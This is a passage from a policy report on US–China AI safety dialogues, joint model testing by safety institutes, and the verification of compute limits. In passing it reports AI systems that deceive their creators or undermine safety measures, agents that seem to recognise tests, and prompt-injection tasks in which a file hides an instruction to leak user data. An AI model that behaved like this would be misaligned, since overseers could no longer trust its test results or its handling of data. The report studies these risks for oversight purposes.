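The wording on nuclear weapons is very close. Kahl said at the webinar that he was proud the presidents had endorsed the principle, a more careful claim than Shanahan's. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the series, went further and traced the agreement to the glossary. But the principle was already in print when the teams published their first terms, only eleven weeks before the Lima meeting.

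The Chinese side's interim report, also from April 2024, covers AI risks, terminology, military scenarios and governance but does not mention nuclear weapons. The Chinese experts may have agreed to the principle in private and preferred not to announce it before their government did. If so, they were following the government's lead in public, though they may also have been advising it privately.

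The idea had appeared in the United States before the group published any text. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, advised the government to declare that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Within days, specialists discussed the commission's advice on AI weapons in a panel, transcribed as *AI and the Role of Confidence Building Measures*. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 made human involvement official policy. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged Russia and China to make a similar commitment.

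Kahl ran Pentagon policy when the review came out and led the American team in the Brookings series a year later. The principle could therefore have come from the government, with the experts in the unofficial talks checking whether the Chinese would accept it. Track 2 would still have been useful, but more as a place to test American policy than as the source of the agreement.

China, too, had already moved some way toward this position. In December 2021 its disarmament ambassador submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations conference, as Zhu Rongsheng's *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* (2021) notes. The position paper called for human control over weapons that use AI, though it did not deal separately with nuclear weapons. China could therefore agree to the Lima statement without changing its doctrine. Neither leader gave up much by agreeing, since no leader is likely to want a machine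 to decide on nuclear war for him.

The Lima statement was narrower than American policy. The 2022 review required a human in every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision, while the joint statement covers only the decision itself. It leaves each country free to let AI analyse radar data and warn of an attack, and a president with ten minutes to decide might well act on that warning. The statement also contains no means of verification.

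The statement therefore changed nothing for the United States, so any effect on policy must have been on the Chinese side. Xi had not previously made this commitment in public. Chinese experts who had discussed the subject for years could have told his officials that the American proposal was not a trap. Shanahan may have seen signs of this, but he has not described any, and the Thailand series offers little written evidence of it. Its paper on testing mentions strategic command and control only as an area where errors could be catastrophic. Shanahan's claim is plausible if it means that Track 2 made the agreement easier, but the evidence does not support the word "only".

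### Objections and replies

Critics complain that these dialogues bring together the same people each time. Kahl considers consistent teams a strength, and Meserole said that dinners and private conversations built the trust that the group later relied on in online meetings. The participants also changed somewhat. Dong joined in 2023, and Xiao said that nearly thirty Chinese experts had contributed in some way.

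The greater weakness is the participants' limited technical knowledge. Sun Chenghao, a member of the Tsinghua team in these talks, joined Xu in asking for more scientists and company staff to take part. Anthropic's head of geopolitics chaired a session in Milan, but one company representative adds little technical knowledge. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) also proposed dialogues with industry and technical specialists. By then, scientists had begun their own meetings on AI safety.

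A more serious objection is that Chinese participants cannot depart from official positions and that the people who control the weapons do not take part. CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* argues that China's military does not want to talk and that the United States knows very little about how that military tests its AI or tries to prevent accidents. Schneider conceded part of this at the webinar, saying that Washington had published its policies on military AI and that the group was still waiting for comparable Chinese ones.

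Chinese participants do not always sound scripted. In a discussion of acceptable error rates in the Thailand series, a Chinese participant suggested that 75 per cent safety would be enough. The Americans asked whether he could accept a one-in-four risk of an accident, and he asked in return whether the accident would mean one dead American. He may have been joking. At the webinar, Lu Chuanying doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human thinking, and Xiao replied that Chinese scientists disagreed fiercely about this. However, Beijing has no fixed line on that question, so their openness is weak evidence of how freely they could speak about Taiwan or nuclear forces.

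Official control can also make a dialogue more informative. If Chinese experts may say only what their government tolerates, their agreement to a principle suggests that the government could accept it. The Soviet members of the academies' talks in the 1980s were useful partly for this reason. But such agreement is not evidence that the military would follow the principle.

Talks may also replace action. From 2019 to 2024 both countries kept developing military AI, and neither gave up a weapon because of these talks. China also declined to join an American-led declaration on responsible military AI that more than fifty governments supported. David Edelman, a former American official in the Brookings series, replies that Track 2 participants can spend a hundred hours on a problem when officials cannot, and that governments can still ignore the result.

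There is no sign that either government would have restrained itself sooner without the talks. The downsides also seem small, provided that participants do not disclose anything sensitive. The former official in the Thailand series assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting intelligence on the Americans, but did not mind because a report to Beijing would deliver the Americans' message faster.

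### The AI talks on the four tests

Most of the evidence about messages comes from American participants. The Thailand group met Pentagon officials before its May 2024 session and planned to brief them afterwards. Its members also talked informally with former colleagues. The former official could only hope that the Chinese side did the same.

| Channel | Continuity | Message transfer | Technical result | Policy effect |
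|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings and Tsinghua, from 2019 | Yes, though more slowly after April 2022 | Likely, through former officials and people close to the Chinese government | Parallel glossaries, with no known official use | Possible help with the nuclear statement of 2024, not shown |
| Thailand series | Probable, if the testing paper is its work | Yes on the American side, on participants' word | Probably a draft code and 22 testing practices, with no known official use | Claimed for the nuclear statement, not shown |
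| Unofficial dialogues on military contacts, 2022–2023 | Yes, on Beran's word | Yes, on Beran's word | None | Possible: some influence on the form of the restored talks |
| Official AI talks, 2024 | No: one meeting | Yes, directly between governments | None | None shown |

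## Scientists' dialogues and joint AI research, 2023–2026

Xu and Sun had asked for more scientists in the unofficial US–China talks on AI, but leading AI researchers already had their own series of talks. In October 2023 four computer scientists founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS): Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. These scientists worried mainly about advanced systems that people could not control, whereas the security experts mostly discussed military AI.

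### Five meetings and five statements

Participants signed a joint statement at each meeting. The names below come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and, for London, from Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

| Place | Date | Signatories | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
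| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | 19, four of them from Chinese institutions | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | 24, including the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI | Red lines that no AI developer may cross |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | About 30, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, and research on verification |
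| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | About 30, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton | Protection against AI systems that deceive their makers |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | The four founders and others | Joint prevention of cyberattacks and biological attacks that use AI |

The first statement came out the day before governments met for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, Bengio called on developers to show that their approach was safe before training a system. Russell wanted to stop any developer who could not show this.

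In Beijing the scientists proposed that nobody develop AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power, deceive their creators, carry out cyberattacks or help people build weapons of mass destruction. The next day they presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. IDAIS reports that the officials were enthusiastic but does not name them.

The Venice meeting dealt with enforcement. Under the plan in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their own governments that a system will not cross the red lines, and countries could close their markets to those that did not comply. In Shanghai, the scientists warned that some AI systems had already undermined their creators' safety measures. They again asked for red lines, this time verifiable ones, which suggests governments had done little with the first list.

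The London statement was narrower and more urgent. Its full text appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories expected that within a year, criminals and terrorists with minimal capacity would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They wanted governments and developers to agree on capability levels that would trigger testing and, if necessary, delay a model's release. They asked for a legal compact on these levels because they did not trust voluntary promises alone. They also asked for compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Rivals can probably agree on such threats more easily than on limits to their own programmes. The United States and Russia, for example, cooperated against ransomware gangs in 2021.

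The number of signatures overstates the support somewhat. In Venice, six of the roughly thirty signatories worked for organisations that ran, hosted or sponsored the series. Almost no one from the American companies that build the most capable models signed. A researcher from Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing, ByteDance's head of research signed the red lines, but no employee of a leading American developer did.

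### Traces in official texts

Zhang, who founded the series, said in FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a source for policies and regulations. He did not name a regulation. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, cites the first two statements in its footnotes, which is a more modest sign of influence but easy to verify.

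The Venice signatories also asked states to encourage AI safety institutes, according to the summary in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). A few months later, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the British and US institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the Chinese government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions. If so, the experts gave Beijing a way to join those discussions, but their warnings were not the main reason for its support.

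In May 2026, less than four weeks after the London meeting, Trump and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, the threat the scientists had stressed. But Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already shown how good AI was becoming at cyberattacks, so officials had reason to worry even without advice from scientists.

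American policy in June differed from what the scientists had asked for. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe an order by Trump under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing.

### A shared list of research problems

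Singapore's government invited more than 100 people from 11 countries to a meeting on AI safety research on 26 April 2025. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta worked there with scientists from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The result was a list of problems worth studying, which Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, sorted into three areas:

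- Risk assessment: measuring how likely and how severe the harm from a system could be
- Development: specifying what a system should do, building it accordingly, and checking the result
- Control: monitoring systems after release and intervening when something goes wrong

MIT physicist Max Tegmark said in The Star's *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust* (2025) that "the Americans and the Chinese agree" on the work to be done.

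The consensus gives examples of "areas of mutual interest" but does not rank research by how willing rivals are to share it. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but exchange safety information because a crash hurts the whole industry. AI developers might likewise share thresholds for unacceptable risk, standards for managing risk, and some testing methods, because these would do little to help a competitor build a better model. Other safety research is harder to share because it helps make systems follow instructions reliably, and people will pay more for such systems.

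The group met again on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei sent people, though none of the three appears among the 2025 contributors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) added a fourth area, the resilience of society, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They include giving an agent no more access than its task requires and making sure that people can interrupt it.

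Casper and Mindermann call the consensus "not a policy document". They also concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use those methods. A list of research priorities cannot provide those incentives, even if many countries agree on it.

### Two scientific reports for governments

Governments at the Bletchley summit asked for a regular scientific assessment of advanced AI. Bengio chairs the resulting International AI Safety Report. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sent a draft to reviewers who included nominees of 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The nominees gave technical feedback, but the writers decided what to do with it, so no government could veto a finding. The seismologists in Geneva, by contrast, had worked by consensus. A government that nominates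 a reviewer supports the process without endorsing the text.

China nominated an expert for the 2026 edition. The United States had supported the first edition but declined to support this one. American scientists still wrote much of it, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts. No major Chinese AI company appears among the industry reviewers, although Yao and Zhang were senior advisers.

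In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign-policy think tank, cited the report to argue that managing AI risks had become a global issue. This shows that the findings reached people who advise the Chinese government, though the think tank was arguing for cooperation and may have cited the report only because it supported that case.

The United Nations has also set up a panel on AI's benefits as well as its risks. The General Assembly approved its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China and Russia voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel still includes two Americans, along with two Chinese members, because everyone serves in a personal capacity. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair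 it.

The panel published its first findings that July in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It estimated that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. It also warned that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Governments discussed the report on 6 and 7 July in Geneva, where a White House adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth.

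Neither report makes policy recommendations. Tanner and colleagues explain that the UN panel's co-chairs feared that recommendations would politicise its evidence. Avoiding them makes the scientists acceptable to more governments but also easier to ignore, as a similar limit did for the seismologists in Geneva.

These channels are less independent of one another than they look. Bengio led both reports, co-founded IDAIS and helped plan both meetings in Singapore. Yao, Zhang and Russell took part in three of the four. Participants in a July 2026 policy discussion saw views on AI risk converging and attributed this partly to the two reports. Some of this convergence may come from the same people repeating their views in several places.

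### Writing papers together

Agreeing on research priorities is easier than doing the research together. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2023, scientists in the United States and China wrote about four times as many AI papers together in 2021 as in 2010, and more than scientists in any other pair of countries. But the number grew by only 2.1 per cent from 2020 to 2021. The pandemic may explain part of the slowdown. The figures also cover all AI research, and safety is a small part of that.

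American rules had also become stricter. In 2020 the first Trump administration barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers whose institutions it linked to China's military. A 2022 law denies federal research money to scientists in certain foreign talent programmes, including Chinese ones. When the two governments renewed their 1979 science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research.

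U.S. export law generally exempts research that scientists intend to publish. It can still apply to unpublished technical details, even if an American shares them with a Chinese colleague inside the United States. American and Chinese scientists can therefore jointly publish a method for testing models more easily than they can jointly test an unreleased model.

### Advice to organisers

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), published the same day as the first IDAIS statement, gives organisers practical advice. Fynn Heide signed that statement and later ran the Safe AI Forum, which organises the IDAIS meetings, so the meetings are partly a test of advice he helped write.

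Guest and colleagues recommended inviting mainly technical people who do not represent governments, including some from third countries, so that the meeting feels less like a contest between two rivals. They also recommended that some participants return each time to build trust, while others be new. IDAIS followed this advice fairly closely. Bengio, Yao and Russell signed all five statements, while many other signatories changed. But the organisers also brought in more experts on policy and governance, who can carry a message further than most computer scientists.

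The advice on agendas was to solve problems together and avoid anything like a negotiation. If the whole group gets stuck, organisers should divide it into smaller working groups. They should steer discussion away from military uses of AI, which encourage participants to think about winning, and from technical details that could help someone build a more powerful system. IDAIS limited its statements to risks that both countries share. But its participants had to agree on a text within two to four days, which is a kind of negotiation and may have left less time for problems they could not resolve.

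Interpreters and glossaries can reduce misunderstandings. IDAIS published its statements in English and Chinese. The Singapore group printed a short glossary in English and stated that its definitions applied only to that document. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had spent years on terminology, but they needed definitions that would also work in talks between governments.

Guest and colleagues suggested meeting in neutral places such as Singapore or Switzerland. IDAIS met twice in China and never in the United States. The location affected follow-up, because in both Beijing and Shanghai the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials, while there is no public record of a similar session with American officials. Guest and colleagues also advised publishing a summary so that each side could see that the other's experts were worried. IDAIS's signed statements do this well,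 but it has not published an account of what governments did about its earlier demands.

### Who pays

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their donations, has published what it gave or advised others to give to several dialogues:

| Dialogue | Grant |
|---|---|
| US–China talks organised by Carnegie China | $100,000 |
| US–China AI talks organised by Brookings | $100,000 |
| A US–China session on AI and biological risks | €115,000 |
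| US–China talks on nuclear risks | $200,000 |

The grant for biological risks seems to have supported the series that met in Thailand in 2024. Two larger grants, of $2.4 million and $3 million, included some money for talks among Americans, Chinese and Russians. Founders Pledge also recommends funding FAR.AI, the umbrella organisation for IDAIS, but does not specify an amount.

Much of the cost is travel and hospitality. Founders Pledge defends business-class flights, good hotels and evening drinks, arguing that they make senior people more likely to come and to speak frankly. Organisers and participants told its researcher that Chinese guests often read prepared statements in the formal sessions and are more candid outside them.

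These sums are tiny compared with what companies spend on AI, so a single donor can keep a channel going, or end it by losing interest. The Berggruen Institute worked with IDAIS on the Venice meeting, and the Berggruen name also appears among the funders of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, so a change of mind there could affect dialogues among both scientists and security experts. Donors who worry about catastrophes tend to pay for meetings about catastrophes. Chinese participants may care more about access to chips, but are unlikely to find an American charity that will fund a dialogue on it.

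The people who assess these dialogues also belong to a small circle. Founders Pledge thanks Oliver Guest, who helped write the advice to organisers, and Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the 2026 safety report. It says it is not making a definitive case that dialogues work. It does credit the Pugwash black-box proposal with helping to move the test-ban talks forward, although Kennedy and Khrushchev still could not agree on inspections.

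Private money has the advantage of letting scientists meet without their government's approval. Governments have also helped. Singapore's government organised the two meetings there, and Britain's AI Security Institute helps to run the secretariat of the safety report.

### Statements signed and policies changed

Official US–China talks on AI lapsed between May 2024 and May 2026. In that time IDAIS met in Venice, Shanghai and London, and the Singapore group held its first meeting. American scientists also kept working on the safety report after their government withdrew its support, and two joined a UN panel that it had voted against. The scientists' participation despite their government's position is better evidence of continuity than meetings that both governments wanted.

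By May 2026 the scientists had signed five statements and agreed twice on what to study. There is no public sign that the American or Chinese government changed a policy because of them.

| Channel | Continuity | Message transfer | Technical result | Policy effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, from 2023 | Yes, with three meetings while official talks had lapsed | Yes to Chinese officials, on the organisers' word; little evidence on the American side | Proposed red lines and safety measures, with no known official use | Claimed by a founder, not shown |
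| Singapore Consensus, 2025–2026 | Yes: two meetings, the first during the lapse | Likely, since some officials took part, though none from the US federal government | Two lists of research priorities and ten principles for AI agents | None shown |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes, but without American government support in 2026 | Yes, through the nominees; a Chinese think tank has cited it | A shared summary of the evidence | None shown |
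| UN scientific panel, from 2026 | Too early to judge | Yes, to all member states | A preliminary report | Too early to judge |

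## Working groups on model security and compute, 2023–2026

The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 asked for research on verification, meaning ways to check, without relying on a country's word, that it is keeping an agreement. If Americans and Chinese did this research together, they would have to build and test things jointly, and the work might make one side's AI more powerful or the other's less secure. Some American and Chinese researchers already accept a degree of risk by writing AI safety papers together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on such papers. Most American papers on the subject still have no foreign author.

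### What could go wrong

Joint work on safety could speed up AI development everywhere, because some safety methods, such as training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, also make systems more useful. It could also help the weaker partner catch up by giving it knowledge or equipment it lacked.

Bucknall and colleagues add two dangers that have less to do with progress in AI. Researchers may have to reveal other national secrets, because they need to know a lot about a country's computer networks to estimate how much damage an AI system could do to them. A hostile partner could also use the project to do harm, for example by hiding a back door (a secret way in) in software that both sides rely on.

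They then compare four areas of research. The table gives an example of each and what seems to be the main worry.

| Area | Example | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much compute a training run used | Inspectors may learn about a rival's hardware and its weak points |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States may push for rules that favour their own companies |
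| Shared infrastructure | A computer cluster for safety research | A partner may misuse the cluster or tamper with it |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model could help an attacker | The tests may reveal secrets, or ways to get more out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be less challenging than the other two. Verification checks a claim that somebody has already made, so the checker need not learn much more than whether the claim is true. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allow foreign observation flights but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Protocols mostly record what all parties already know, and agreeing on them requires no access to another country's systems.

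Evaluations are harder because a good tester tries to get the best performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A tester who shares such a trick with a rival may therefore improve the rival's models.

This ranking is a judgement about risk only. Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits of the four areas and do not claim to have found the most suitable one. They all worked at Western institutions, and two worked for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the scientists' dialogues. The mathematics of verification is easy to share, but verification becomes sensitive once somebody has to enter a building. A Chinese team might rank the areas differently, since foreign inspectors in a data centre could seem much more dangerous than an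 exchange of test questions.

### Topics that give little away

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy approaches the same problem from a dialogue planner's point of view and recommends subjects that participants can discuss using only public information. These include lessons from each country's AI regulation, the details of red lines for developers, and ways to share the benefits of AI with other countries without spreading dangerous abilities.

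Some technical research also qualifies, such as studies of how AI systems interact. In the "flash crash" of 2010, fairly simple trading programs harmed financial markets by reacting to one another. No country can prevent such accidents alone, because the systems belong to different owners. Research on these interactions also does little to make any single system more capable. IAPS also suggests research on how to stop AI systems from seeking power, and on tests for abilities that would help a system escape human oversight.

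Discussing even a safe topic can reveal sensitive information. If a developer's staff mention that they have begun testing for a dangerous ability, listeners may conclude that the developer's newest model has it. If one delegation keeps returning to biological weapons, the other may wonder what it has seen. The most useful discussions would draw on what participants know about unreleased models, which is the information they should keep to themselves. IAPS acknowledges this trade-off but does not resolve it.

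It is less clear whether such leaks would make the two countries race harder. IAPS cites one theoretical model in which developers who know more about their rivals' progress are more dangerous. In a later model, this is true only when a small lead greatly improves a developer's chance of winning the race. IAPS therefore thinks national security is a stronger reason for discretion than fear of a race.

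The security of model weights is an awkward subject because, although neither government wants criminals to steal the weights of a powerful model, each fears theft by the other most. Bucknall and colleagues suggest working on general standards, including ways for an outsider to confirm, without seeing the weights, that a company protects them. The company would keep its particular defences secret because, as IAPS notes, anyone who knows them in detail is better placed to steal the weights.

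There is a nuclear precedent for sharing security technology with a rival. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. They protected each country mainly against its own officers or terrorists, so neither superpower lost anything when the other installed them. Better protection for model weights, however, would also keep out the rival's spies, and a government that profits from stealing them has less reason to help.

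American politics would add to the difficulty of a joint project on protecting model weights. After the Cox Report of 1999, even supervised visits between weapons laboratories looked like espionage, and such a project would invite the same accusation.

### A network of allies

Governments have done most of their joint work on AI testing with friendly countries. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) records that Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched a network of AI safety institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. These institutes are mostly government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The network first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as its first chair, according to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes*.

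The network's ten members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a member, and it had not joined the countries that promised at the Seoul summit to build the network. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* notes that Chinese representatives did attend the summit, and that the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed its voluntary safety commitments.

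In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American institute has also dropped the word and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). When the network met in Seoul in 2026, it still had the same ten members, including the United States but not China, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

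A network without China can show how hard joint testing is even for countries that trust each other, but not whether rivals stay in contact when relations break down.

### Three joint tests

| Test | Models | Tasks | Languages | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and questions in many languages | Up to 14 | United States, Britain, Singapore |
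| Results in June 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Handling harmful requests | 10 | All members except the United States |
| Results in July 2025 | Two models as agents for fraud and leaks, two more for cybersecurity | Fraud, leaks of private information, cybersecurity | 9 for fraud and leaks | All members except the United States |

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes a first test, which was supposed to be easy, in which three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems. All three showed it eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step. The model answered 94.8 per cent of the problems correctly in the British team's test and 96.4 per cent in the American team's, but only 89.9 per cent in the Singaporean team's.

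The teams exchanged their code and records of the model's answers, and found that their software set different limits on answer length and extracted the final number differently. After they corrected this, Singapore's result rose to 96.2 per cent. On reading comprehension, the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. The American team, which had written more detailed instructions for the model, got the highest score.

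American and Chinese testers would face the same problem but trust each other less. Suppose both governments agreed that no company may release a model that scores above 90 per cent on a dangerous task. For the same model, an American team measures 96 per cent and a Chinese team 90. Each would suspect the other of manipulating the result, and they could resolve the dispute only by exchanging code and logs, as the allies did. Rivals would do better to agree on every detail of a test before anyone sees a result.

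*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second test, in which the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to find out whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. Models were usually slightly less safe in other languages, though within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. They were best at resisting requests to violate copyright and worst at resisting "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. In some languages, a model would warn the user that a request was harmful and then give part of the instructions anyway.

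The third test concerned AI agents. In one type of task, the user asks for something harmless, such as reading a file, but the file contains a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. A safe agent does the task and ignores the hidden instruction. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, found that one agent passed 33 to 57 per cent of all the tasks on fraud and leaks, depending on the language, and the other passed 14 to 35 per cent.

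These scores are low partly because an agent could fail by refusing a harmless task or, in some tasks, by being unable to use its tools. The models are also at least a year old, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

Two of the lessons about method matter more for any future agreement. AI judges disagreed with human judges in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, so governments cannot yet leave the scoring to AI. A few agents also seemed to notice that they were in a simulation. One made up a false identity, as instructed, and remarked that people should use such simulations responsibly. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, passing the test is weak evidence that it is safe.

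By its 2026 meeting the network had completed its first guidance on good practice for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose a test, keep results comparable, and get the best performance out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals should hesitate to share knowledge of this last kind. Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible about tests, but would withhold data on weapons and cyberattacks and details of successful jailbreaks.

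### Who would test with whom?

It isn't obvious which bodies should run joint tests if the United States and China wanted their own. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* compares CAISI with the China AI Safety and Development Association. CAISI is a US government agency that tests models under voluntary agreements with the leading American developers. The Chinese association is a network of existing institutes. It does not test models itself, but several of its members do. One of these, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US government's Entity List, which restricts exports to it.

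CAISI also has weaknesses as a partner. It cannot stop a company from releasing a model. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations for a time. The Asia Society says that American officials, including those from CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety specialists.

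It suggests starting with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, because neither government wants other countries or terrorists to acquire such weapons. But Bucknall and colleagues cite tests for these risks as an example of work that involves national secrets. The two views are compatible if the governments share only part of the work. For example, they could agree on which abilities would be too dangerous to release while each keeps its own test questions. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected to exchange good practice with China on testing models, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

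### How to check a limit on training

Compute is an attractive target for limits because it depends on physical hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that fill large buildings and use as much electricity as a town, so it is harder to hide than copying an algorithm. Two governments could therefore agree to cap the number of calculations in a single training run.

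No country has an established method for checking such a ceiling, and Bucknall and colleagues describe the technology as nascent. A check would probably combine four steps:

1. Count the chips. Only a few factories make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could begin with production and sales records, follow serial numbers to each data centre, and make spot checks of shipments. The count tells a rival how much computing power a country has.
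2. Measure the electricity. A site's power supply limits how many chips it can run. This gives away the least, because outsiders can often see power lines and cooling equipment in satellite images.
3. Examine the records of workloads. These would show which chips worked together, for how long, and whether they were training a model or answering customers' questions. They could also reveal a company's plans and how efficiently it trains.
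4. Inspect the site. Visitors would compare the chips and cables with the declaration and test whether the records are true. They might also learn how the site is protected and where its hardware is vulnerable.

The hardest part is verifying the records, since an operator can easily write a false log. Convincing verification may require inspecting the model itself.

### One data centre in numbers

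Suppose the two governments agree on a limit of 10²⁶ calculations for one training run. President Biden's executive order of 2023 used this number as a threshold for reporting, until President Trump revoked the order. The compute *C* of a training run is:

*C* = *N* × *r* × *u* × *t*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *r* the calculations each chip can perform per second, *u* the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and *t* the time in seconds.

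The operator of an imaginary data centre declares 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations per second, roughly the speed of a leading chip from 2023. If 40% of that capacity does useful work (*u* = 0.4), the site performs 8 × 10¹⁸ useful calculations per second and would take 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days, to reach the limit of 10²⁶ calculations. Each chip might draw 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so the whole site should use about 28 megawatts at full load.

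If the operator had hidden another 10,000 chips, the site could reach the limit in 96 days, but it would use 42 megawatts, 50% more than its declaration implies. Inspectors could see this from the electricity meter without entering the building, unless the operator also had a hidden source of power.

The meter would not detect cheating that uses only declared chips. Suppose the operator reports three separate 60-day training runs, each using about 4.1 × 10²⁵ calculations, well under the limit. If the second run starts from the weights produced by the first, and the third from those produced by the second, they are really one run of about 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations, which is over the limit. The chip count and electricity bill would be the same whether the runs were separate or continuous.

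To tell a new training run from a continued one, inspectors need evidence about the weights. In one possible method, the operator regularly saves a copy of the weights and gives the inspectors a fingerprint of it, a short code calculated from the file that would change if the file did. Later the inspectors choose a few stretches of training at random. They also always include the beginning of each run, because a new run starts from random numbers and a continued one starts from weights that already work. The operator produces the saved weights and data for those stretches, and a computer repeats the training to check whether it produces the next saved copy.

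Repeating one day of a 60-day training run would take a sixtieth of the original compute. It would also expose the weights, the data and the training method, which are the company's most valuable secrets. A sealed computer at the site could repeat the day and report only "match" or "no match", but both governments would have to trust it. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a country helping to develop such a tool could hide a back door in it to fake compliance. They suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

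The two sides would also argue about the numbers. The declared site needs 193 days to reach the limit if *u* is 0.3 instead of 0.4, and 116 days if *u* is 0.5. Many chips work about twice as fast when they use less precise numbers, so the agreement would have to define what counts as a calculation. Each side could choose assumptions that suited it, as both did with the seismic formulas in 1959.

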